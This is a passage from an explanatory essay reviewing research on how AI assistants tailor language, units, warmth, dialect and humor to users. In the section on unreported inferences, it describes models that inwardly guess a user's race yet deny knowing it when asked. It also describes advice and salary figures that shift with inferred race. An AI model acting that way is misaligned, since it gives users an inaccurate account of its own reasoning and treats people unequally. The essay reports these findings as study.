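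An instruction to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced average erasure by 29 percent. Some of that gain was superficial. In one model's output, the share of cases in which a word survived but lost its social meaning rose from 8 to 23 percent. For example, "kindly" stayed in the text but meant only an ordinary "please". No speakers of the three varieties judged the results, only 89 of the texts were Nigerian, and the experiment didn't include large commercial models.

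The models' edits also have a reasonable defense, since the user had asked for a more professional text. An accountant in Pune writing to a client in Ohio may want "revert back" removed, because an American could read it as a request to undo something. But the models made the same change without any information about whether the reader was in Ohio or in the same office. For a colleague in Pune, the rewrite is more distant than the original, and the user may not notice that anything but the grammar has changed.

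The objection is right that plain English belongs to a particular group, but an assistant presumes less by answering in it than by rewriting a user's words in it. A cook in Lagos loses very little if a recipe uses plain international English, which is probably close to what the cook learned at school. The same cook loses more if the assistant turns an invitation to an aunt into the English of an American office. Plain English is practical for replying to a stranger because a great many people outside the group can read it, but that doesn't justify correcting how those people write to each other.

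Asking for a local variety instead can produce a caricature. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), one linguist reports that requests for Nigerian or Jamaican English return a good deal of Nigerian Pidgin or Jamaican Creole, which are distinct from the standard English that educated Nigerians and Jamaicans write. Another contributor asked for a paragraph of academic writing in Nigerian English and also got Pidgin, but saw it as a step towards making such varieties visible. These were informal trials rather than a systematic test, but they suggest that an assistant that guesses a user is Nigerian and tries to write accordingly could offend them, which is worse than boring them with plain English.

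### Warmth that changes with the language

The default manner also depends on the language the user writes in. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. The conversations were split evenly across three models and the 20 most-used languages on Claude.ai. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each one. The researchers then arranged values that tended to appear together along four scales.

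On a scale from warmth to rigor, Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, which it showed through polite language, humor, playfulness and approval of the user's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Claude was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so the differences don't simply reflect Hindi speakers asking for more encouragement.

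Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may come away with different ideas of how good it is. A user who mistakes warm approval for an assessment may invest money because of it.

The differences are averages, and the four scales together capture only about 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder adds that the labeling model came from the same family as the models under study. Anthropic tested whether it labeled some languages differently from others but couldn't fully rule this out. If the labeling model mistakes ordinary Hindi courtesy for special warmth, some of the gap comes from the labeling.

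Anthropic doesn't know what causes the rest. It suggests that Claude may have learned its intended character less consistently in languages with less training data, or that the data in some languages contains more professional writing. It also leaves open whether the variation is desirable. A manner that seems friendly in one language can seem intrusive in another. But Anthropic says it didn't deliberately choose the variation, and it hasn't yet asked speakers of these languages what they want.

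Even if the average Hindi speaker did want more warmth, language would be a poor guide to what any one of them wants. Someone in Delhi who writes to Claude in Hindi at home and in English at work may get more encouragement at home, with no sign that the difference comes from the language rather than the quality of the work.

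## Whether a model can tell who it is talking to

An assistant would need a default less if it could infer from the conversation where a user lives and what they are likely to know. Researchers have tested whether models can do this with clues ranging from a French phone number to a few hedging words, and the results depend heavily on the clue.

### Recognizing a country

Miao and colleagues built CAPRI, a set of 4,992 short English conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each ends with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows or how much a chair costs. The same conversation has versions for up to ten countries (Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and at six levels of cue.

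| Level | What the model sees in a French version |
|---|---|
| No history | Only the final question |
| Neutral | A conversation with generic wording, such as "an online platform" |
| One cue | The conversation up to the first cue, such as the shop Fnac.com |
| Two cues | The conversation up to the second cue, such as a phone number in the French format |
| Full conversation | Both cues and the rest of the chat |
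| Stated | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

Models had two tasks. In one, they named the user's country. In the other, they answered the question with a number and a unit, and Miao and colleagues scored only the unit. For example, a model that misread a thermometer could still pass if it gave a French user the temperature in Celsius.

With no cue, the models almost never named the user's country correctly. One cue raised their accuracy to about 80 percent, and two made it almost perfect. They chose the right units 30 to 60 percent of the time with no cue, and this improved much more slowly as cues were added. Models that could identify users as French still gave some of them the wrong unit.

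The prompt for the units task included an instruction that the answer should be "customized to the user's preference and cultural background". CAPRI therefore measures whether models can adapt when a developer asks them to. It doesn't show how often they adapt without being asked, which is what matters to a cook who opens a chat window.

The gap largely closed when Miao and colleagues told the models to infer the user's background before answering. The strongest models then chose units about as accurately as they named countries. Small models had more trouble using the inference to answer. The largest Gemma 4 model explicitly used the inferred background to choose its answer in 93 percent of its written reasoning, compared with 3 percent for the smallest. The averaging formula from the case for matching needs both steps, so a good inference doesn't help a model that then ignores it.

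A program that ignored the conversation and always answered in metric units and dollars would still be right about 74 percent of the time on this test, because most of the ten countries use metric units. Improvement from one cue level to the next is therefore better evidence of adaptation than a high score.

When models were given only the final question, most answered that the user's country was unknown. Those that named a country usually chose the United States, as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did 94 percent of the time. Yet the models mostly answered in metric units, which most Americans don't use day to day, and gave prices in dollars.

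How often each unit appears in web text explains only part of this pattern. In the web text that Miao and colleagues searched, "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other currencies in the study combined, which fits the models' default to dollars. But about 70 percent of speeds were in imperial units, and the models still preferred metric. The American default that Luther and Brown found in survey answers evidently doesn't extend to all of the models' habits.

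CAPRI also has questions with no right answer, such as whether a clock shows afternoon or evening. Models gave more varied answers as cues accumulated, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reacted more to the presence of a cue than to the country it indicated. When the first cue appeared, the model switched from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries.

### Recognizing a group within a country

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found much weaker recognition when they studied race in the United States. They took requests for medical, legal and salary advice and added one of four cues: a first name, an earlier conversation, an explicit statement, or African American Vernacular English. In the dialect version, a user writes "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." They then asked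 three models whether the user was Black, white or unknown.

| Cue for a Black user | Llama 3.1 8B answered "Black" | GPT-5.2 answered "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name (range across three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo 2, a small open model, recognized 65 percent of the explicit statements and labeled almost everyone else white. With no cue, Llama also labeled nearly every user white, whereas GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown".

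These results are compatible with CAPRI's. Miao and colleagues planted cues that point to one country, and people from that country checked them. Tonneau and colleagues took the earlier conversations from real Americans, who wrote about whatever interested them. One Black man, for example, had asked whether a 2011 Cadillac Escalade could run on electricity. Ordinary text also contains more clues to a writer's country than to their race, since Black and white Americans shop at the same chains and write phone numbers in the same format.

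A model can infer much more about a user from a strong cue than from a weak one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one user in ten is French, and 90 percent of French users but only 1 percent of other users give a phone number in the French format. Among 1,000 users, 90 French users and nine others do so, so a user who gives such a number is 91 percent likely to be French. Now suppose one user in ten belongs to a group in which 3 percent of members ask about electric cars, compared with 2 percent of other users. Among 1,000 users, three members of the group and 18 others ask, so a user who asks is only 14 percent likely to belong to it.

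A model that reasoned perfectly and always gave the most likely answer would never pick this group, so it would score zero on a test that counts how many members it recognizes. The figures under 2 percent may therefore reflect sound judgment about weak evidence as well as a lack of skill. A cautious model could also avoid guessing by answering "unknown", whereas the CAPRI prompt asked for a nation.

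Tonneau and colleagues found that a model's advice depended more on the kind of cue than on the race the cue suggested. They measured how much each cue shifted a model's answers from its answers without a cue. The shifts were almost identical for Black and white users with the same kind of cue (an average correlation of 0.98), but less similar for users of the same race with different kinds of cue (0.66). As with Gemini's clock, a model can seem to be responding to a person when it is responding to added text.

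### Inferences that a model doesn't report

A model can also use a guess about the user without disclosing it. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested for this in small versions of Gemma, Llama and OLMo, using 14,000 scripted chats about stereotyped or neutral interests. At several points, they inserted the phrase "I think the race of this user is" and examined the model's internal activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier they had trained on introductions where users did or didn't state their group.

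After stereotypically Asian topics such as miso soup, the probe classified Gemma's representation of the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. But when the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 percent of the time.

Indirect requests revealed more of what the model had inferred. After one such conversation, a user who hadn't mentioned any background asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A user who asks what the assistant has inferred may therefore get a reassuring answer that doesn't match its behavior, as happened when Kantharuban and colleagues asked chatbots about race.

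The probe is limited as evidence because a conversation about miso soup may activate the word "Asian" in the model even if the model has concluded nothing about the user. The festival story is more convincing because the inference affected the reply, but such effects were less consistent in replies than in the models' internal activity.

Stating an identity helped the models recognize it, but stereotypes sometimes overrode what the user had said. When white users discussed interests associated with another race, the probe found the stereotyped group in Gemma's internal activity more often than the group the user had named. The probe also showed that Llama assigned users a gender they hadn't stated in up to 38.6 percent of conversations. In replies to indirect questions, only Gemma consistently mentioned the wrong gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

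Steering corrected the models' errors about identities that users had stated, but it didn't help when users hadn't stated one. When Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to steer the models towards having no information about the user, the replies generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often. Replacing a model's guess with a fact seems easier than stopping it from guessing. All three models were small and dated from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

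### Names

A first name is one of the few cues an assistant may have before the user types anything, because many services store it with the account. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 900 names from 30 cultures and found that models often assumed a cultural background from the name alone. The assumptions were especially strong for Korean, Russian and Indian names. When several countries shared a name, models tended to associate it with only one or two of them. A model might therefore suggest paella to a user named Maria, even if she is from Manila, Lisbon or Kraków.

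Other experiments found that names had little effect. Tonneau and colleagues tested requests for advice and found that names produced almost no average difference between Black and white users. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. A model asked what to cook can choose a dish from a particular culture, but a question about unpaid overtime gives it no similar choice. An assistant that passes a test with legal questions may still suggest kimchi to every Korean user who asks for a recipe.

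Names can also affect how a model judges a person. *Name of Thrones* (2025) examines how models rank students' status based on their names. East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls, ranked higher if they had a Western first name. A student who goes by Grace at school and Ji-woo at home could therefore be assessed differently depending on which name is on her essay.

### Replies that change without a guess about the user

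The way someone phrases a request can change the reply even if the model infers nothing about who they are. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. The first version used features that linguists associate more with women: hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", collective words such as "we", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely". The second minimized these features. A request to improve a sailing instructor's cover letter became "maybe we could work together to sort of polish up this introduction" in the first version and "Make this first cover letter better" in the second.

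GPT-4 and three smaller models generally responded to the woman-associated wording with plainer text and shorter words. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications. On a formality scale based on parts of speech, GPT-4's emails averaged 60.2 for the woman-associated wording and 63.1 for the other, while its job applications averaged 66.0 and 67.7. The main text also reports a significant difference for resignation letters, but the appendix lists the same comparison as not significant. With only 27 letters, the result is unclear.

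A model that copied the user's style would also produce differences like these. Van Koevering and Field found that the complexity of a request explained at most 34 percent of the variation in the complexity of the reply. The woman-associated requests also contained many times more politeness markers, yet the replies were about equally polite, so the models didn't copy every feature of the user's style.

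The study gives weaker evidence that the models inferred the user's gender. When the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name, the name had almost no effect. They suggest that models may still use wording as a proxy for gender. A simpler explanation is that models respond to the wording itself, whoever wrote it. Tonneau and colleagues found a clear case of this with OLMo, which never identified a user as Black from dialect but changed its advice in response to dialect more than the other models did.

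The rewritten requests may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use, since people rated the woman-associated versions less realistic than the others (3.35 versus 4.33 on a five-point scale). In the researchers' illustration, the reply to a request containing "let's" and "our" begins with "I'd be happy to help you" before the draft email. If openings like this were included when the replies were scored, some of the difference was in the text around the email.

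Plainer writing isn't necessarily worse, either. A hiring manager with eighty applications to read may prefer short words. In *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, Dunham (2026) quotes Van Koevering as saying that an AI judge chose the replies to male-associated wording "most of the time", but the paper's results are more mixed. When asked which of two authors seemed more competent, GPT-4 called 67 of 103 usable comparisons a tie, chose the reply to male-associated wording in 25, and chose the other reply in 11.

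Van Koevering also told Dunham that slang or British spelling might have similar effects, though the study tested neither. That would be a problem for an assistant that matches the user's register. A casual tone is harmless in a recipe, but an employer reads a cover letter without seeing the request behind it. Van Koevering and Field propose training models to write for the document's audience. A user could then ask for help in any style without that style appearing in the letter.

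### Telling the model who the user is

A developer can avoid relying on hints by writing a persona prompt, an instruction that describes a person for the model to imitate ("You are a retired teacher from Lagos") or address ("The user is a retired teacher from Lagos"). Only the second kind is relevant to recognizing a user. Models seldom miss such a description, but they may give it too much weight.

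*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models. The cues were a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation, each in two forms. The models then answered questions about health, law, salaries and other subjects. Cues for the same group had broadly similar effects on average, but often led to different conclusions about which groups a model treated differently. The most explicit cues generally produced the largest differences between groups.

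Gemma 3's answer to one health question changed with the kind of cue it was given about the user's gender. It answered yes when it was given no information about the user, and also when it was given earlier conversations from men, women or non-binary people. When users stated their gender in the form "I am...", it answered no to all three groups. When the prompt gave the user's name, only users with men's names got a yes. Weeber and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. A developer who had tested only one kind of cue could have concluded that Gemma treated everyone alike or that it favored men.

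Stored descriptions can influence later conversations too. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* tested this with ChatGPT accounts. The researchers put four political opinions, on subjects such as abortion and gun rights, in either the custom instructions or ChatGPT's memory, then asked eight questions about other subjects. ChatGPT mentioned the economy and local concerns more often to accounts with Republican-leaning opinions, and democracy and global concerns more often to accounts with Democratic-leaning ones. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects.

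The experiment was small, and the researchers interpreted the answers by hand, so chance may explain some of the differences. It also showed how hard it is to predict what an assistant will remember. ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers stated the opinions up to ten times, but it saved a long summary after eight messages in which they discussed abortion and gave reasons. It then saved an opinion on diversity programs after a single sentence. Users who vent about politics may not expect it to affect a later answer about city planning.

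These findings add a reason to ask cooks about their oven rather than their nationality, since a model told "I'm British" can draw on everything it associates with being British. Likewise, a developer's instruction to "Give temperatures in Celsius" leaves less room for stereotypes than "The user is a 60-year-old British man."

### What each mistake costs

The mistakes differ in how easily a user can notice them.

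| Mistake | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a useful cue | A cook who mentions Tesco gets only Fahrenheit | An obviously unsuitable unit |
| Guessing the wrong background | Maria from Manila gets a recipe for paella | An ordinary suggestion |
| Using a background that is irrelevant | A user's presumed race changes the suggested salary | One plausible figure |
| Letting the request's style affect the document | A hesitant request produces a plainer cover letter | One acceptable letter |

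A cook who wanted Celsius can correct the unit in one message, but a job applicant would have to send the same request from another account or in another style to find out that the salary or letter could have been different. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's salary suggestions differed by about $1,200 depending on the race it inferred, after they accounted for the job and the cue. A user is unlikely to notice a difference of that size, yet it could affect every later raise. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about personalization that changes advice than about missing a user's preferred unit.

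Some uses of a guess also require more precision than others. A model that mistakes an Austrian for a German still gets Celsius and euros right, but it is more likely to make mistakes if it uses regional slang. A model would therefore be better at choosing units, and worse at passing as a local, than its accuracy at naming countries suggests.

Even a model that knows a user's country for certain can't be sure the user will understand an idiom. Suppose that 70 percent of Americans and 10 percent of other people know the phrase about spiking the ball. If a model is 80 percent sure that a user is American, the chance that the user knows the phrase is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 58 percent. If the model is certain, the chance is 70 percent. With the original payoffs from the worked example, using the phrase without an explanation is best only when that chance is above 90 percent, so the assistant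 should explain it in both cases.

### People with more than one background

Most of these tests assign each user a single background, which makes the results easy to score but leaves out many people. CAPRI treats French users as needing Celsius and euros. But someone who truthfully says "I am from France" may have lived in Chicago for ten years and have a Fahrenheit oven and a salary in dollars. A model that scored perfectly on CAPRI would still give this person oven temperatures in Celsius.

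The people who checked CAPRI's conversations were often in a similar position. Miao and colleagues required them to have lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past 15 years, but most now lived in the United States or Britain. They had to answer as the chatbot and suit their answers to the user in the conversation. The researchers discarded the work of people who ignored the cues and used only the units of the country where they now lived. This was reasonable for the task, but such people would probably need those same units if they were using an assistant themselves.

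Mixed cues are also normal for people with several backgrounds. Neplenbroek and colleagues treated it as a clash when a user stated one race and discussed interests associated with another. A white man who grew up in Seoul, or who simply likes miso soup, would regularly give the same combination of cues. He would have to keep correcting a model that trusted his interests over his stated race, while a model that relied only on his stated race might overlook how well he knows Seoul.

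The cook from France doesn't have to choose between backgrounds either, and can ask for a recipe in French with temperatures in Fahrenheit.

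## How users react when an assistant speaks as an insider

A user may understand an in-group greeting and still not want to hear it from a machine, so an assistant that has correctly guessed a user's background still has to decide whether and how to act on the guess. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which people received suggestions in a dialect or slang they used themselves.

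### Testing two sociolects

A sociolect is a way of speaking associated with a social group. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested two American sociolects. African American English has its own grammar and pronunciation as well as vocabulary. Queer slang consists of words and phrases used mainly by LGBTQ+ people. The researchers recruited 498 Black Americans and 487 LGBTQ+ people who said they often used their group's sociolect and were confident they understood it.

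Participants watched two short videos and answered ten questions about each. The questions, such as what color watch a woman was wearing, were hard on purpose. An agent offered suggestions in standard American English for one video, and a second agent used the participant's sociolect for the other. GPT-4 had translated the suggestions in advance.

| Group | Standard version | Sociolect version |
|---|---|---|
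| African American English | "Of course, I think it's..." | "Fa sho, I feel like it's..." |
| African American English | "Of course, I'm fairly certain it's..." | "Fa sho, kinda certain it's..." |
| Queer slang | "Hi there, I'm somewhat confident it's..." | "Hi diva, I'm somewhat confident it's..." |
| Queer slang | "Great choice, I believe it's..." | "Fierce choice, I believe it's..." |

Every suggestion stopped before the answer, so participants could judge the agent only by its manner. They then chose either to use the agent's response or to work out the answer themselves. They expected to gain points for using a correct response and lose points for a wrong one, though nobody kept score.

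The statistics cover the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 speakers of Queer slang who said that one agent "definitely" used the sociolect and the other did "not at all". The results therefore apply to unmistakable insider talk and may not hold when an agent uses the sociolect more subtly.

Basoah and colleagues report the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. Speakers of African American English relied on the standard agent for 72.0 percent of questions and on the other agent for 68.4 percent. That gap of about 3.5 points is small compared with the standard deviation of about 29 points, so *d* is 0.12. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random rating from the higher set is higher than one from the lower set about 56 percent of the time, compared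 with 50 percent if there were no difference.

| Measure | Speakers of African American English | Speakers of Queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher for standard (*d* = 0.12) | No significant difference (0.08) |
| Trust | Higher for standard (0.19) | No significant difference (0.03) |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard (0.20) | No significant difference (0.07) |
| Frustration | Higher for sociolect (0.22) | Higher for sociolect (0.25) |
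| Social presence, such as a sense of human warmth | No significant difference (0.06) | Higher for sociolect (0.23) |
| Final choice of agent | 70% chose standard (0.43) | 50% chose standard (0.01) |

The 0.43 for the final choice, which the main text gives as 0.44, measures how far 70 percent is from an even split. It isn't directly comparable with the figures above it, even though it looks like the largest effect.

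According to the abstract, both groups relied more on the standard agent. Queer slang speakers did rely on it more on average, at 71.2 percent against 68.7, but the *p*-value is 0.09. This means that if the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about nine experiments out of 100, and researchers usually require fewer than five.

Some participants may also have trusted the agent less in African American English because it sounded less sure, whatever they thought of the dialect. Those suggestions often changed the expression of confidence as well as the greeting, as when "fairly certain" became "kinda certain", while the Queer slang suggestions changed only the greeting.

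Participants also typed nothing to either agent, so neither agent could match how they wrote. The experiment therefore tests an assistant that has correctly guessed a user's group and opens in that group's sociolect uninvited, not one that waits for the user to write that way first.

### Four different objections

Participants explained in their own words why they chose an agent, and the researchers tagged the comments by theme. The critical comments contain several complaints, each of which a developer would have to handle differently.

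| Objection to the sociolect agent | Tags, African American English | Tags, Queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural or exaggerated | 17 | 34 |
| Disrespectful or mocking | 7 | 26 |
| Wrong for the context | 3 | 14 |
| Not how an AI should sound | 2 | 18, plus 14 for a clash with expectations |

Better writing might resolve the complaint that the language was unnatural. GPT-4 produced the Queer slang by imitating drag celebrities such as RuPaul, and three of the ten suggestions began with "Yasss queen!" One participant objected that even people who use the slang don't talk like that constantly. For African American English, the researchers kept phrases that at least four out of five raters identified as that dialect. But the raters came from all backgrounds, and a caricature can be easier to recognize than real speech.

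Even an accurate imitation can come across as mockery. One participant accepted that some Black people do speak like the agent but still found it insulting in that setting. Another disliked the idea of an AI using such language, especially if its programmer wasn't Black. A cheerful tone doesn't prevent this. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models wrote stereotyped portrayals of African Americans in extremely positive language, so a developer who screened only for hostile words would miss them.

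Some participants didn't mind the sociolect itself but thought it was out of place in a quiz about a video. One would have chosen the standard agent for professional matters and either agent for casual ones. An assistant could address this objection by using slang only in casual conversation.

One participant wrote, "I don't want robots talking like humans." More convincing slang would make that complaint worse. The same person might also dislike "We all know that cousin" in the chicken recipe, although the phrase belongs to no particular sociolect.

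Basoah and colleagues attribute the preference for standard English among speakers of African American English mainly to the agent's failure to use the dialect naturally or respectfully. The participants' comments support this only modestly. Far more of them praised the standard English agent, with 78 calling it easy to understand, 58 mentioning its formality and 27 its reliability. Many participants seem to have wanted a clear, professional tool more than they resented the agent that used the dialect.

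That preference may reflect prejudice about dialects. Eight comments treated African American English as improper English, and participants were used to technology that speaks standard English. A developer can respect what users choose today without concluding that standard English is inherently more trustworthy.

### Who enjoyed it

About 120 of the 399 speakers of African American English chose the agent that used their dialect. In the comments, 44 people said the agent resonated with them, more than the number who made any single complaint. One wrote, "Her answers felt more like me talking." Another had never seen an AI use African American English before and found it very relatable.

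Speakers of Queer slang were more enthusiastic. Nearly a third, 156 people, described positive feelings such as fun, and one wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Twenty-eight complained that the standard agent was bland or generic. A developer who removed all the slang would take away something these users enjoy.

The two groups may differ because of how people learn each sociolect. Basoah and colleagues point out that many people grow up speaking African American English with their families, while most learn Queer slang later. People may be more protective of a language they learned at home. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

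Users who enjoy an assistant might also accept its mistakes more easily. Both groups relied on whichever agent they preferred for about 73 percent of questions, compared with 67 percent for the other one. Neither agent had shown them an answer, so better information can't explain the difference. The figures don't show whether the liking or the reliance came first.

### A lighter dialect, or a familiar voice

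Users may prefer standard English even to a light version of their own dialect. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite a chatbot's lines in light, medium and heavy African American English. Twelve students who regularly spoke the dialect rated conversations about subjects such as shopping, healthcare and education. The standard version scored best on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for its role. The heavy versions, which contained many words respelled to suggest pronunciation, scored worst. The raters also noticed that most models sounded like a young man, although the intended character was a middle-aged woman.

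In speech, by contrast, eight raters, some of whom had also judged the text, preferred an African American voice to a standard American voice reading the same standard wording. They found the African American voice easier to communicate with and more like themselves. An accent can suggest a shared background without replacing clear phrases with slang. A text assistant can only imitate an accent through spelling, and such spellings featured prominently in the least popular text versions. Both panels were tiny, though, and judged other people's conversations.

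Speakers of other dialects also seem to want an assistant to use a milder form of their dialect. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six English dialects compared two versions of a reply, one in dialect adapted for an assistant and one in the stronger dialect a user might write. They preferred the assistant's version in 53 to 99 percent of comparisons, depending on the dialect. Some called the stronger version too colloquial. Both versions were in dialect, so the comparison can't show whether they would have preferred standard English to either.

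Some evidence favors matching a user's identity. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) describes research by Liao and He on text chatbots for psychotherapy. Users felt closer to a chatbot that shared their racial identity and were more satisfied with it, and African American participants had the strongest preference. Finch and colleagues describe the match there as one of skin tone in the chatbot's picture. A user might welcome a familiar face on a therapy chatbot and still dislike an imitation of their dialect. The picture also presents the chatbot as a member of the user's racial group, although software has no race.

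### When the chatbot has to choose a "you"

An assistant writing in French or German can hardly avoid choosing between the informal and formal "you" (the T and V forms), whereas one writing in English can leave out "diva". In 2019, researchers in Zurich tested that pronoun choice with 284 people from the French- and German-speaking parts of Switzerland. Participants clicked through the opening of a scripted conversation with MIA, a health chatbot that an insurer had developed. The versions differed only in the pronoun, which was *tu* or *vous* in French and *du* or *Sie* in German.

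Participants rated which form of address they would like on a scale from 1 (familiar) to 11 (formal), with a midpoint of 6. French speakers leaned towards *vous*, averaging 7.2, and German speakers towards *du*, averaging 4.7. Neither average was near the end of the scale.

The pronoun alone had no significant overall effect on how people rated the chatbot. Its effect depended on language, age and gender together.

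| Participants | Form with higher ratings among younger users | Form with higher ratings among older users |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking women | *tu* | *vous* |
| French-speaking men | *vous* | *tu* |
| German-speaking women | *du* | *Sie* |
| German-speaking men | *du* | *Sie*, with a steeper drop for *du* |

The researchers conclude that chatbots should personalize their form of address, but the evidence for doing so by age and gender is thin. Dividing the 284 participants by pronoun, language and gender leaves about 35 in each group, and because their ages ran from 18 to 84, each group has roughly five people per decade of age. The same pattern appeared in nine of eleven ratings, but the same people gave all eleven, so the nine results are not independent.

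The follow-up tests were also less useful than they look. A developer needs to know whether the same kind of user would rate one pronoun above the other. Only one significant result made that comparison: with age, French-speaking women became more likely to recommend the *vous* version than the *tu* version. Most of the others compared French-speaking women who saw *vous* with German-speaking men who saw *du*, which doesn't help anyone choose a pronoun for either group.

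Older French-speaking men gave *tu* higher ratings, yet age and gender had no significant effect on the form people said they wanted. The researchers see this as a sign that people can't always predict what they will like. With groups this small, chance is another good explanation. A developer could reasonably set different defaults for French and German, but guessing a user's age and gender to pick a pronoun seems unwise. In German, ratings of *Sie* barely changed with age, so it is a cautious choice for a health service with a mixed public.

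Research on people and companies gives developers no simple rule either. De Hoop and Schoenmakers (2025), in *Perception and Processing of Address Terms*, report that Dutch consumers preferred advertisements with the informal pronoun but guessed a higher price with the formal one. French and German participants were more positive about recruiters who used the formal pronoun in an online job interview. Preferences can therefore change with the purpose of a message, even within one language.

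Users may not say when an assistant uses the wrong pronoun. In one Belgian experiment that de Hoop and Schoenmakers describe, very few Dutch speakers noticed that two company texts used different pronouns. In a French experiment, people read stories told in the first or third person, then answered a questionnaire about how absorbed they had been. First-person stories scored higher when the questionnaire used *vous*, but the difference disappeared when it used *tu*. The researchers suspect that an unexpected *tu* unsettled readers. If so, a chatbot that uses the wrong pronoun could distort a user's answers to other questions, even if the user never complains about it.

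### Friendly jokes and teasing

The kind of jokes a chatbot makes may matter more than how much it jokes. For *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) built a German-language chatbot that recommended films. They randomly assigned its 172 users to one of five versions: one that teased, one that used friendly humor, one that joked at its own expense, one that was serious, and GPT-4o with no personality instructions.

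Users were least satisfied with the teasing chatbot, rating it 2.77 on average, against 3.51 for the friendly one, 3.69 for the serious one and 3.68 for the one with no personality instructions. Friendly humor did no better than seriousness, and enjoyment of the conversation didn't differ significantly among the five versions. With 31 to 39 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from friendly jokes. But the jokes produced no clear gain even in film recommendations, one of the safest settings for a chatbot to use humor.

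Dregger and colleagues object that Bhattacharjee and colleagues' earlier experiment with a humor slider treated humor as a single quality. A user who asks for "some humor" may want a light remark about a film but not a joke about their taste in films. Old friends like those Kotthoff studied in Vienna can tease each other because of their friendship, which a chatbot doesn't have with a user it has just met.

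Jokes the chatbot makes about itself are more promising. Participants rated the humor of the version that made them at least as friendly as the humor of the version designed to be friendly. Such jokes can also rest on the shared knowledge that one side is a machine. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) studies stand-up comedy built on that fact, but its participants were mostly Asian, so it can't establish whether the jokes work equally well elsewhere. A joke about being a machine can also turn into a joke about graphics cards, which again requires the right audience.

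A model may not be a good judge of which joke to tell. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) had five models choose the funniest card in 9,894 rounds of the party game Cards Against Humanity. The models' choices agreed only modestly with people's and considerably more with one another's. A second model asked whether a joke is funny may therefore repeat the first model's mistake.

Figurative language has somewhat better support. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) analyzed three collections of English questions for which people had chosen between two chatbot answers. In one collection, more figurative language raised the odds that people would choose an answer by 58 percent. In another, friendliness raised them by 29 percent. Neither quality had a significant effect in the third. These results favor a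 livelier style for some users, but they don't show that people like idioms from another country, because metaphors that anyone can follow also count as figurative.

### Did anyone understand?

None of these experiments tested whether users understood the familiar wording. Finch and colleagues report a score called "Comprehension", but it measures how well the chatbot seems to understand the user. Dregger and colleagues measured satisfaction, enjoyment and social presence, and the Swiss researchers measured qualities such as trust and usefulness. A cook could give the chicken recipe top scores on all of these measures without knowing what "spiking the ball" means.

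In a closely related study, Basoah and colleagues selected participants who said they understood the sociolect. Even so, participants warned in 17 comments that Queer slang might be unfamiliar to some users, a group the experiment had screened out.

In the earlier worked example, an unexplained reference gained 1 point if the user understood it and lost 4 if it confused them. These experiments are mainly evidence about the gain, because most participants could be expected to understand what they read, so the size of the loss is still a guess. For sociolects, the gain looks small or negative on average. If it is zero, an unexplained reference can never score higher than plain wording, even when the assistant is certain that the user knows the phrase. A common idiom such as "piece of cake" may do better, since it doesn't imitate a particular community.

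The design of *Mind the Style* (2026) could help fill the gap. Participants navigate a map with a chatbot's help, and the researchers record whether they succeed and how satisfied they are. A similar experiment could phrase a necessary instruction as an idiom and record which participants take a wrong turn.

There are also few tests with users from several countries, and most of them are about something other than wording. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed attitudes to chatbots for emotional support in seven countries. British respondents were the most favorable, followed by Americans, and the Dutch were the least favorable. A developer who tested a warm manner only in London and New York might overestimate how welcome it would be in Utrecht.

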